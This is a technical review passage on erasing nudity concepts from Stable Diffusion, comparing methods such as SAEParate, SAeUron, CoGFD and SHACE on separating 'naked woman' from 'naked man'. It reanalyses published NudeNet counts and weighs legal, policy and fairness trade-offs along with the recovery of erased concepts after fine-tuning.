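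When SPEED erased nine targets, including cats, bananas and Spider-Man, using substitutes chosen by SELECT, a classifier still recognised the target in 0.5% of images, compared with 36% for a fixed generic substitute and 46% for the empty prompt. Neighbours survived about equally well in all three cases, at 91% to 93%. But the comparison changed both the substitute and the list of concepts to retain, which contained siblings for SELECT and unrelated concepts for the fixed substitutes.

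### Clothed workers as siblings of nudity

For nudity, Zhang and colleagues chose siblings that differ in clothing or activity. They replaced "nudity" with "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "sexual" with "a gardener planting flowers in a public park". Other candidates included a beekeeper in a protective suit and a dentist examining a patient.

NudeNet's counts on I2P, with breasts and genitals added together for each sex, were:

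| Method | Substitute | Female parts left | Male parts left | All exposed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 285 | 30 | 647 |
| SPEED | Empty prompt | 125 | 4 | 265 |
| SPEED | "a person wearing clothes" | 31 | 7 | 75 |
| SPEED | Chosen by SELECT | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| MACE | "a person wearing clothes" | 24 | 2 | 80 |
| MACE | Chosen by SELECT | 5 | 6 | 33 |

The more specific substitutes removed much more female nudity than "a person wearing clothes" did, but they made little difference to male nudity with SPEED and left slightly more of it with MACE. The male counts are too small to rank the substitutes. Still, with SELECT's choices, 5 of the 6 breasts and genitals that remained after SPEED were men's, compared with less than a tenth before the edit. Changing what replaces "nudity" doesn't necessarily help if the word itself mostly covers female nudity.

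The stronger removal also worsened FID on COCO, from 25.8 with the substitute "a person wearing clothes" to 31.6 for SPEED, and from 9.2 to 14.3 for MACE.

SELECT is therefore tested for selection on objects and for coverage on nudity, where all the siblings wear clothes. Its definition would also allow selection between the sexes, because "naked man" and "naked woman" are siblings that both describe naked people and differ in sex. To erase only "naked woman", "naked man" would have to go on the list of retained concepts, with "clothed woman" as the substitute. If SELECT chose the substitute automatically, it might pick "naked man", since "a naked man on a beach" is as natural a phrase as "a naked woman on a beach". The edited model would then generate naked men from prompts for naked women. Even with the right list, a matrix edit such as SPEED would have trouble isolating the combination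 of "naked" and "woman".

Erasing male and female nudity as separate targets creates a different conflict, because "naked man" would be on the retained list for one erasure and the target of the other. Zhang and colleagues met this problem when they erased 100 celebrities at once, since some of the siblings to be retained were themselves targets. They solved it by retaining one fixed list of 100 other celebrities.

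### Combinations of harmless parts

CoGFD, the method that did best at removing a cat in one style, is designed to erase combinations of concepts. A harmful theme such as underage drinking can appear in many forms, so Nie and colleagues first expand the target to cover these forms, then protect the individual concepts that make it up.

For the expansion, one language model draws up a graph of related concepts and another checks it for errors. The graph links "kids drink wine" to equivalent phrases such as "children consume wine", to more specific ones, and to the separate concepts "kid", "drink" and "wine". CoGFD then trains on phrases from the graph. Let $D(p)$ be the total difference between the noise predictions of the edited and original models for the phrase $p$, counted over the early denoising steps. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the loss is

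$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\,e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The first term falls as predictions for the combination move away from the original, but it levels off near zero, so further change soon lowers it very little. The second term grows faster and faster as predictions for the parts change, which discourages damage to them.

Removing links from the graph shows what each kind contributes. The table gives CLIP scores, which should be low for the erased combinations and high for their parts:

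| Version | Combinations | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| Full CoGFD | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Without links to the parts | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Without equivalent phrases | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| Without more specific phrases | 24.6 | 27.9 |

Without links to the parts, the method erased slightly more of the combination but damaged the parts much more. Without equivalent phrases, it erased less of the combination.

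In another test, Nie and colleagues collected 100 phrases for each of ten harmful themes. They trained on one phrase per theme and used the other 99 to generate 495 images, which people checked. CoGFD produced fewer harmful images than the five baselines, including UCE and ESD, on all ten themes. None of the tests involved nudity.

CoGFD combines both aims, since its graph covers a theme and its loss distinguishes the combination from its parts. It is the most direct candidate here for erasing "naked woman" alone, but both steps would need changes. The graph might treat "naked person" as equivalent to "naked woman", which would extend the erasure to men. The checking model catches some errors of this kind, as in the drinking example, where it changed "youth drinks beverage" to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages".

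The other difficulty is that CoGFD would try to preserve both "naked" and "woman", the parts of "naked woman". If Stable Diffusion mostly draws women for "naked", as it does for "nudity" and "a nude person", preserving "naked" would preserve much of the target. The retained concepts would instead have to be "naked man" and "clothed woman", which specify both sex and clothing.

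## Erasing "naked woman" and "naked man" separately

Only one published study seems to have erased "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate targets and measured the effect on both. Kim and colleagues did this in an appendix to the SAEParate paper, to test whether their method could separate closely related concepts outside the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. Other researchers have used the two phrases together to erase nudity as a whole. Wei, Li and Marculescu put pictures of nude women and nude men in the same forget set, and Cassano and colleagues trained SAEmnesia on both phrases but counted this as removing a single concept.

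### How the test worked

Kim and colleagues recorded Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations at block up.1.1 while it generated images from 5,000 randomly chosen COCO captions and a small number of prompts containing "naked woman" or "naked man". COCO captions often describe people in everyday clothes, so the training data probably included both clothed and naked people.

After training, the autoencoder's features distinguished naked women, naked men and ordinary captions. Every sample was closest to the average pattern of its own group. The average patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for bears and towers in the ablation test on UnlearnCanvas, so these groups overlapped more than those objects did.

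Kim and colleagues used the bare phrases "naked woman" and "naked man" as prompts to choose which features to suppress, then used 20 validation prompts to tune the settings for each target. They published settings for objects and for combinations of object and style, but not for the two nudity targets, so the strength of each edit is unknown.

For the final test, they generated images from sexual I2P prompts and counted exposed breasts and genitals with NudeNet. They don't give the number of prompts. It could be small, since the nudity subset that Novello and Tonello use has only 142. The counts were:

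| Model | Erased target | Female breasts | Female genitals | Male breasts | Male genitals | All female | All male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 316 | 24 | 11 | 3 | 340 | 14 |
| SAEParate | Naked woman | 85 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 89 | 14 |
| SAEParate | Naked man | 250 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 266 | 0 |
| SAeUron | Naked woman | 242 | 11 | 17 | 2 | 253 | 19 |
| SAeUron | Naked man | 234 | 8 | 14 | 1 | 242 | 15 |

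With SAEParate, erasing "naked woman" left 89 female and 14 male detections, while erasing "naked man" left 266 female and 0 male detections. One edit may have been stronger than the other, but a difference in strength alone would have shifted both counts in the same direction. Because they shifted in opposite directions, the results are good evidence that SAEParate can at least partly separate the two targets.

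SAeUron shows no such separation. It removed 26% of female detections when the target was "naked woman" and 29% when it was "naked man", and it didn't reduce the male count in either case. One would expect this if both phrases had led it to much the same features.

### Recalculating the two accuracies

Kim and colleagues summarise each edit with unlearning accuracy (UA), the share of the target sex's detections that the edit removed, and retention accuracy (RA), the share of the other sex's detections that remained.

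When the target is "naked woman", SAEParate has a UA of (340 − 89)/340, or 73.8%, and an RA of 14/14, or 100%. When the target is "naked man", its UA is (14 − 0)/14, or 100%, and its RA is 266/340, or 78.2%.

Kim and colleagues then clip the results, so that anything below zero becomes 0% and anything above 100% becomes 100%. This changes two of SAeUron's four values:

| Method | Erased target | UA reported | UA unclipped | RA reported | RA unclipped |
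|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | Naked woman | 73.8% | 73.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SAEParate | Naked man | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| SAeUron | Naked woman | 25.6% | 25.6% | 100.0% | 135.7% |
| SAeUron | Naked man | 0.0% | −7.1% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

When SAeUron erased "naked man", male detections rose from 14 to 15. When it erased "naked woman", they rose from 14 to 19, which counts as perfect retention after clipping. Both increases are small and could be due to chance. Similar increases occur elsewhere when the initial count is low. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which introduced Co-Erasing, reports that erasing "nudity" with ESD reduced detections of female breasts from 165 to 67 but increased those of male breasts from 6 to 9.

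Clipping could hide a more serious failure. If an edit turned every naked woman into a naked man, female detections would fall to zero and male detections would rise from 14 to several hundred, but the edit would still score 100% on both measures. SAEParate's male count stayed at 14, so it didn't do this, but you can't tell that from the clipped scores alone.

The total stayed at 14 because detections of male breasts rose from 11 to 13 while those of male genitals fell from 3 to 1. These counts are too small to show whether the edit affected men's chests and genitals differently.

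### How much the small counts can support

The 100% UA for men rests on 14 detections. If detections occur independently and an edited model produces $\lambda$ of them in an average run, the chance of seeing none in one run is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda}$$

This chance is 5% when $\lambda$ is 3.0. A result of zero is therefore compatible with a true average of up to about 3 detections, or 21% of the original 14, so the true reduction could be as low as 79%. Allowing for chance in the original count as well reduces this lower bound to about 76%.

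The same reasoning gives approximate 95% ranges for all four SAEParate results:

| Erased target | Measure | Result | Range compatible with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked woman | Female detections removed | 74% | 67–79% |
| Naked woman | Male detections kept | 100% | 44–226% |
| Naked man | Male detections removed | 100% | 76% or more |
| Naked man | Female detections kept | 78% | 67–92% |

The male results are much less certain than the female ones. The data are consistent with both perfect retention of male nudity and a loss of half of it. If Kim and colleagues used the same random seeds before and after the edit, the pictures would be more alike and the ranges could be narrower. But NudeNet often detects two breasts on the same woman, so the detections aren't fully independent, which would make the ranges wider.

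When the target was "naked man", SAEParate kept 266 female detections (an RA of 78.2%) and SAeUron kept 242 (71.2%). A difference of 24 is about what chance alone would produce, so these results don't establish that SAEParate preserves the "naked woman" concept better. Its advantage in removing the target is much clearer.

### What each edit missed or damaged

Erasing "naked woman" left 26% of the female detections. Because the unedited model produced many more naked women than naked men, female detections still outnumbered male ones 89 to 14. Someone who wanted the model to stop drawing naked women would consider this a partial success at best.

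Erasing "naked man" had the opposite problem. It removed every male detection but also 74 female ones, about five for each male one. Detections of female breasts fell by 21% and those of female genitals by 33%.

Pictures of men and women together can't easily explain this loss. The 14 male detections came from at most 14 pictures, and one naked woman usually adds no more than three detections. Even if each of those pictures also contained one naked woman, they would account for at most 42 of the 74. The rest would have come from pictures in which NudeNet found no naked man.

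NudeNet may have labelled some men's chests as female breasts, in which case part of the loss would be correct removal. But this would explain the whole loss only if 22% of the original female detections belonged to men. More likely, some features chosen for "naked man" also respond to naked women. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If detections tend to come in pairs, the range for female retention widens to between 62% and 98%.

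Kim and colleagues checked overall image quality with 1,000 COCO captions. The CLIP score fell from 31.06 to 30.70 with either SAEParate target, and to between 30.5 and 30.6 with SAeUron. FID fell from 71.6 to about 70 with SAEParate, which would normally mean a small improvement, but a change of 1.5 points may mean little. FID tends to be higher with fewer images, which partly explains the high values. These averages suggest that neither edit caused widespread damage, but COCO has too many pictures without people to show whether images of women or men were damaged more.

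### Results for nudity as a single target

Sparse autoencoders look far more effective in tests that treat nudity as one concept. In the SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues used all 4,703 I2P prompts and counted eight kinds of exposed body part, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano and colleagues added results for patch replacement:

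| Method | Female breasts and genitals | Male breasts and genitals | Other parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 284 | 49 | 410 | 743 |
| SAeUron | 4 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| SAeUron with patch replacement | 9 | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 13 | 3 | 31 | 47 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature, with patch replacement | 7 | 0 | 20 | 27 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
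| SAEmnesia, two features, with patch replacement | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Jiang and colleagues reported a similarly low total for PEAK in their own test.

SAEmnesia normally assigns one feature to each concept, but it needed two for nudity. In the training data, "naked man" and "naked woman" were the only nudity-related prompts among 30,000 COCO captions. Cassano and colleagues suggest that this imbalance prevented nudity from concentrating in a single feature.

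Suppressing only the highest-scoring feature removed 95% of female detections and 94% of male ones, so the results don't support the idea that one feature represents naked men and the other naked women. Either that feature responds to both sexes, or the edit damaged the pictures so badly that NudeNet couldn't detect anyone in them. The second explanation is plausible, since 98% of the altered pictures had defects.

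It is also unclear how much the second feature helps. Cassano and colleagues used a multiplier of −49 for one feature and −600 for two, so the drop from 47 detections to 9 could come from the stronger suppression. Their table gives the same CLIP score (30.98) and FID (14.72) for both versions, which is surprising for such different edits. The features may rarely activate on COCO captions, or both rows may report the same measurement. Suppressing each feature alone with the same multiplier would show what each contributes and whether either is specific to one sex.

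### Why the two sets of results aren't comparable

SAeUron left 18 detections in the single-target test but 272 in the test of "naked woman". The two tests cover different body parts. More than half of the unedited model's 743 detections were bellies, armpits, feet or buttocks, which the separate test leaves out. Kim, Lee and colleagues counted 209 detections from the same model and prompts, using a shorter list of parts and a stricter threshold.

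The single-target test uses every I2P prompt, while the separate test uses only the sexual ones, so their results can't be compared directly even when limited to breasts and genitals. Other conditions must have differed too, since the unedited model produced more female detections from the sexual prompts (340) than from the full set (284).

An edit that removes both naked men and naked women succeeds in the single-target test, but in the separate test it would have a UA of 100% and an RA of 0%.

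This difference may explain why SAeUron performed so poorly in the separate test. It removed 99% of female breasts and genitals when the target was nudity as a whole, but only 26% when the target was "naked woman". Cassano and colleagues report that SAeUron needed its 205 highest-scoring features to get down to 18 detections. Those are about 1% of the autoencoder's features, and a set that large probably covers nudity in general. If Kim and colleagues chose settings that balanced removal and retention, a method that couldn't separate male from female nudity would have done best by changing very little.

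Alternatively, their version of SAeUron may have been weaker. Its autoencoder learned from 5,000 captions, compared with 30,000 in the single-target test, and may have suppressed far fewer features. Publishing UA and RA for a range of multipliers and numbers of features would distinguish these explanations. If no setting removed many naked women without also removing naked men, the problem would be SAeUron's features rather than its tuning.

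### A single target under the same conditions

The most useful missing comparison is with an edit that targets only "nudity" and uses the same autoencoder, prompts and detector settings as the separate edits. Without it, we can't tell whether splitting the target removes more male nudity than the usual broad edit, or protects anything that the broad edit would damage.

Kim and colleagues also didn't erase both targets at once. We can roughly predict the result by assuming that each edit removes the same share of detections as it does alone. Erasing "naked woman" would leave 26% of the female detections, and erasing "naked man" would leave 78% of those. About 70 of the original 340 female detections, or a fifth, would remain, and there would be no male detections.

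However, the effects may not combine so simply. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues used SAEParate to erase five objects in sequence. It removed architecture from 96% of the relevant pictures when that was the only target, from 71% after they added bears, and from 98% after they also added birds, butterflies and cats. Over the same sequence, retention of everything else fell from 97% to 88% with SAEParate and from 98% to 5% with SAeUron. "Naked woman" and "naked man" have much more in common than architecture and bears, so their edits could interfere with each other more.

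### Clothed people and couples

Kim and colleagues didn't test prompts for clothed women or clothed men, so the results can't rule out damage to ordinary pictures of either.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which also suppresses features of a sparse autoencoder, reports that erasing nudity sometimes removed the whole person. It attributes this partly to strong suppression but mainly to the lack of a replacement such as "clothed". SAEParate also has no replacement, because it pushes activations away from the target without specifying what should appear instead. A suitable test would be to generate images of clothed women and clothed men with the same seeds before and after each edit, then check whether each person is still present and recognisable.

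Pictures of naked couples would test selection more directly. SAEParate suppresses features separately at each position in the image, so it could in principle change the woman and leave the man beside her unchanged. Checking this would require comparing each picture with its unedited version and recording what happened to each person, because totals for a whole set of images wouldn't reveal it.

The test should also include direct requests for "a naked man" and "a naked woman", since I2P prompts often don't specify a sex. Direct requests would produce many more naked men and show whether the edit follows the user's request.

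### More images and human judgment

The male results need a larger sample. In the original ESD test, Gandikota and colleagues generated one image per I2P prompt, using the random seed supplied with each prompt. If Kim and colleagues repeated their test with ten sets of seeds, the unedited model should produce about 140 male detections instead of 14. A result of zero after the edit would then be compatible with a true remaining share of at most about 2%. Retraining the autoencoder would show whether the separation depends on a lucky run.

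NudeNet would still make mistakes with more images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a NudeNet threshold of 0.8 because lower thresholds produce many false positives. In Kim and colleagues' test, people could check every male detection in a few minutes, since there were only 14 from the unedited model and 14 left after "naked woman" was erased. They could then look through a random sample of the other images for naked men that NudeNet missed.

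## Choosing between a broad target and separate ones

Someone who runs an image generator can erase "nudity" as one target, erase both "naked woman" and "naked man", or erase only one of them. The best choice depends on what the generator is for and whom the erasure should protect. It can protect people who might be depicted naked without their consent, as well as users who don't want to see nudity.

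| Erased target | Whom it protects | What stays possible | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nudity" | Women more than men, with most methods | Clothed people | Nude art and anatomy, and some clothed women |
| "Naked woman" and "naked man" | Both sexes, if both edits work | Clothed people | Nude art and anatomy, and shirtless men |
| Only "naked woman" | Women | Male nudes and shirtless men | Female nudes, including medical ones |
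| Only "naked man" | Men | Female nudes | Male nudes, shirtless men and some female nudes |

### What different uses need

A general consumer app, such as one for making greeting cards, has little use for nudity of either sex, and a single broad target is the simplest way to erase both. The main weakness is that most methods leave a larger share of male nudity than of female nudity. Erasing "naked man" as well might close this gap, although nobody has compared the two approaches under the same conditions. The second target would add little to a method such as PEAK, which removed nearly all detected nudity of both sexes with one broad target.

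A life-drawing tool needs to generate nudes of both sexes because art students practise drawing both. Erasing "nudity" would remove the tool's whole subject, and erasing only "naked woman" would remove half of it. The operator would do better to leave Stable Diffusion unedited and restrict how people use the tool, such as by checking ages and refusing names or photos of real people.

Medical illustration also needs nudity. With "naked woman" erased and "naked man" kept, a tool might be able to illustrate a testicular examination but not a breast examination. Female patients would then get less information than male ones, because the edit applies regardless of why someone wants the picture. Adding phrases such as "breast examination diagram" to the retained concepts might help, but they overlap so much with the target that protecting them could weaken the erasure.

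Erasing "naked man" could also remove the bare male chests that a swimming club needs for posters of a man in trunks. In the test by Kim and colleagues, 11 of the unedited model's 14 male detections were chests, and none of the 11 remained after SAEParate erased "naked man". The counts don't show whether those men were otherwise clothed. If they were, the club would consider most of the removal excessive. To keep images of men in trunks, the club would probably need to erase a narrower target, such as "man with exposed genitals", and include "man in swimming trunks" as a retained concept.

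### Laws and platform rules that depend on sex

The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* lets people sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly shares an intimate image of them without consent, for either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The definition covers images of an identifiable person's "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", as well as some sexual acts. A picture of exposed genitals can therefore qualify for either sex, while a topless picture of a woman can qualify when the same picture of a man would not.

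The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing non-consensual intimate images, draws on this definition and also covers AI-generated images. The Senate has passed a bill, S. 1837, that would extend the right to sue so that it covers digital forgeries.

The civil law protects identifiable people, so it is no reason to stop a life-drawing tool from generating nudes of invented people. It also has exceptions for matters of public interest and for images shared in good faith for medical education or treatment.

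Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, a rule for Facebook and Instagram, makes a similar distinction and covers AI-generated images as well as photographs. It bans visible genitals and anuses, close-ups of buttocks, and visible female nipples except in the context of breastfeeding or protest. Meta allows some medical nudity with a warning label and lets adults see nudes in real-world art, such as photographs of paintings and sculptures.

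None of the choices in the table above matches these definitions. Erasing only "naked woman" leaves male genitals, which both the law and Meta's rule cover. Erasing "naked man" as well may remove bare male chests, which neither covers. The definitions therefore support treating men's and women's chests differently, but not keeping male nudity in general.

An operator who wanted to follow them would need to erase genitals for both sexes but breasts only for women. PEAK comes closest because its features seem to divide nudity by body part. However, switching off its breast features removed male chests as well as female breasts, so it would still need to separate the two.

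### The case for treating women and men differently

Most people in non-consensual sexual images are women. In *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cites a UN report that puts women's share of victims at 90%. The UN report is from 2018, before Stable Diffusion was released, and covers the sharing of intimate images in general. People who make fake nudes may choose different victims from people who share real photos, so the figure is only a rough guide to how users misuse image generators.

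If the share is close to 90%, removing female nudity prevents more harm than removing the same proportion of male nudity. An operator who can't remove both equally well then has good reason to start with "naked woman".

Meta makes a related argument in its reply to the Oversight Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*. The Board had recommended criteria for nudity that don't discriminate by sex or gender identity, and in June 2023 Meta agreed to implement this only in part. It argued that allowing all nudity for all genders would risk serious harm to privacy and dignity, including through non-consensual images, and that the harm could be worst for women and for people who are non-binary or don't conform to gender norms. Meta bases this on its earlier policy work, but the reply includes no figures from it.

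Some members of the Oversight Board also doubted that Meta could control non-consensual images without a rule that took sex into account, though they agreed in principle that it shouldn't restrict expression based on sex. Other members noted that human rights law allows distinctions based on sex if they are reasonable and objective and serve a legitimate aim. A third group wanted a rule that made no distinction at all.

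These arguments support restricting female nudity, but they don't show that anyone benefits from keeping male nudity. An operator can prioritize erasing female nudity and still erase both. Separate targets would let the operator suppress "naked woman" more strongly. SAEParate might need this, since it removed every detected male part but left about a quarter of the female ones.

### The case against

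Giving priority to women can leave men with much weaker protection. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Receler cut detections of female nudity by 91% and of male nudity by 56%. Suppose 90 of every 100 victims are women and 10 are men. If the number of victims fell at the same rates, about 8 women and 4 men would remain, and men would go from a tenth of the victims to about a third. If the edit left male nudity alone, about 8 women and all 10 men would remain. Real misuse won't follow benchmark counts this closely, but the example shows how a small group can become a large share of the remaining victims.

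The 90% figure also applies only to the people in the pictures. A consumer app user who doesn't want to see nudity has the same reason to object to a naked man as to a naked woman.

Stricter rules for women's bodies can harm women too. The Oversight Board criticises Meta for treating women's breasts as sexual by default. It cites research in which up to 22% of the images of women's bodies that Instagram removed were apparently removed by mistake. Concept erasure carries a similar risk, since some methods that erase nudity also make clothed women appear less often in generated images.

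A division into two sexes fits transgender and non-binary people poorly. The Board's decision concerned two Instagram posts by a couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. Both showed bare chests with the nipples covered, and the captions discussed one partner's upcoming chest surgery. Meta removed the posts under its rule on sexual solicitation, then restored them after the Board took up the cases. Meta's automated nudity classifier had flagged one post twice, although neither broke the nudity rule.

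The Board found that Meta's rule requires moderators to judge a person's sex from appearance and then look for signs of gender identity. If they are unsure, they apply the stricter rule for women, a practice Meta calls "default to female". As a result, Meta would ban a picture of bare nipples if a woman posted it but could allow the same picture from someone who identified as non-binary.

An image generator has even less information than a moderator, who can read a caption in which someone describes their gender. A generated person has no identity beyond the prompt and the picture. If an operator erased "naked woman" and kept "naked man", the result for a transgender man could depend on whether the model drew him with breasts. Erasing both avoids choosing between them, but a body with a less common combination of features might match neither target well. A broad target doesn't require dividing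 bodies by sex, although the model's bias still affects what the erasure removes. With any of these choices, the operator should test prompts for transgender and non-binary people separately.

More precise erasure is also more useful for censorship. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people could use SAEParate to censor or unfairly suppress content. They call for transparent definitions of the targets, careful evaluation and human oversight.

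Users can fairly easily notice when a model no longer produces any nudity. However, a government could demand a model that draws a man and a woman kissing but not two men, and users might mistake the missing pictures for ordinary failures. An operator who erases one kind of person from one kind of scene should therefore publish the exact target and the retained concepts.

A person's sex is also a poor substitute for consent, which matters most for the people in the pictures. In another decision, the Oversight Board recommends that Meta treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that the person didn't consent. That test is the same regardless of sex. Erasing nudity from a model can't apply it, because the edit doesn't distinguish real people from invented ones. An operator could apply it by refusing to sexualise named people or uploaded photos, whether or not the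 model can draw nudes.

### What extra targets cost

Erasing more targets usually does more damage to everything else. The five-object test by Kim and colleagues shows how the damage builds up with each new target. In the table, the removal figures are averages over all the targets erased so far:

| Latest target | Removed by SAeUron | Kept by SAeUron | Removed by SAEParate | Kept by SAEParate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
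| Architecture | 33% | 97.9% | 96% | 97.1% |
| Bears | 50% | 93.3% | 78% | 93.9% |
| Birds | 89% | 87.3% | 91% | 92.5% |
| Butterflies | 98% | 18.4% | 76% | 88.8% |
| Cats | 99% | 5.0% | 83% | 87.7% |

After all the targets had been added, SAeUron had removed nearly all of the target content and nearly everything else. Its removal of architecture rose from 33% to 100% as the other targets were added, probably because the images were getting worse in general. SAEParate kept far more of the other content but removed some targets less completely.

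Most of SAeUron's loss in retention came when Kim and colleagues added butterflies as a target. Retention fell by 69 percentage points, compared with about 5 or 6 points for each of the two earlier targets. The settings for butterflies may have been unusually destructive, or the combined edits may have passed some limit. Kim and colleagues report only one order of adding targets, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

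The row with two targets is the most relevant to male and female nudity. Erasing bears as well as architecture lowered retention by 4.6 points with SAeUron and 3.2 points with SAEParate. This suggests that a second target needn't lower retention much, although two closely related targets could interfere more. Retention would also fall further if an operator split nudity by age group, setting or artistic style.

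Each target also needs its own examples and settings. With SAEParate, the user has to choose how many features to suppress and how strongly. The multipliers for single objects ranged from −0.1 for statues to −10 for jellyfish, so a setting that works for one target may be far too weak or too strong for another.

The exact multiplier mattered less for object-style combinations, where the average of removal and retention stayed between about 86% and 88% for values from −5 to −11.

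Most of the computing time goes into training. SAEParate's autoencoder for objects took 46 hours to train on one high-end GPU, and adding a target it hasn't learned may mean training it again. Generating a picture takes 2.99 seconds, compared with 2.93 for the unedited model. A second target should add very little time, because one pass through the autoencoder can suppress the features for both.

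Separate targets also take more work to test. With a broad target, an operator can check that nudity is gone and that clothed people remain. An operator who keeps one kind of nudity also has to check that the model can still generate it.

### Whether erased nudity comes back

A model can regain an erased concept when someone fine-tunes it later, even for an unrelated purpose. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They erased nudity with seven methods, then trained each edited model to draw a particular dog. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity according to NudeNet. The last column covers three common kinds of fine-tuning:

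| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 70–83% |
| SPM | 44% | 52–60% |
| ESD | 44% | 34–57% |
| UCE | 28% | 53–58% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 12–14% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 17–30% |
| SHACE | 2% | 2–6% |

A strong result before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a lasting one. Co-Erasing and SHACE both started at 2%, but much more nudity returned with Co-Erasing.

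Li and colleagues propose SHACE, which first identifies the parts of the model's attention layers that stay most stable during fine-tuning. It leaves those parts unchanged and makes its edit in the rest, so that later training is less likely to undo the erasure. ResAlign, which also resisted recovery well, accounts for future fine-tuning during the erasure. Li and colleagues warn that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee protection if someone deliberately trains the model on the erased concept.

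The results don't show whether male or female nudity returns more easily. Li and colleagues counted an image as a failure if NudeNet found any of nine exposed parts, including feet, armpits and male chests, so some of the increase may come from images most people wouldn't call nude. All five of their published example prompts for nudity describe women or goddesses. Male nudity could return at a different rate without changing these figures much.

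This risk matters most when users can download the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers for a consumer app can decide whether anyone fine-tunes it, and can test it again after any fine-tuning. SAEParate also suits a hosted service better than a public download, because anyone who has the files can run the model without the autoencoder.

Keeping "naked man" while erasing "naked woman" might make the erased concept easier to recover, because the model could still draw bare skin, nude poses and much of the same anatomy. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that harmless concepts related to the target, such as "skin" for "nudity", help a model relearn what it has lost. "Naked man" is much closer to "naked woman" than "skin" is, so the effect could be stronger.

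No published experiment seems to have tested this for male and female nudity. Li and colleagues show that nudity can return even when nobody has deliberately kept one kind of it, so recovery doesn't require a closely related concept to remain. Whether keeping one makes recovery faster or more complete is still unknown.

The method in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* would also be poorly suited to selective erasure. It trains the model so that fine-tuning it on an erased concept makes related harmless concepts break down. An operator who wants no nudity at all may accept this, but for one who had promised to keep male nudes, an attempt to restore "naked woman" could destroy "naked man" too.

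A direct test would erase "naked woman" from two copies of a model and "naked man" from only one of them. Both copies should produce equally little female nudity at the start. Researchers would then fine-tune both on the same unrelated data and compare how much female nudity returned. If more returned in the copy that could still draw naked men, selective erasure would be less safe than erasing both, in a way that tests on a freshly edited model can't detect.
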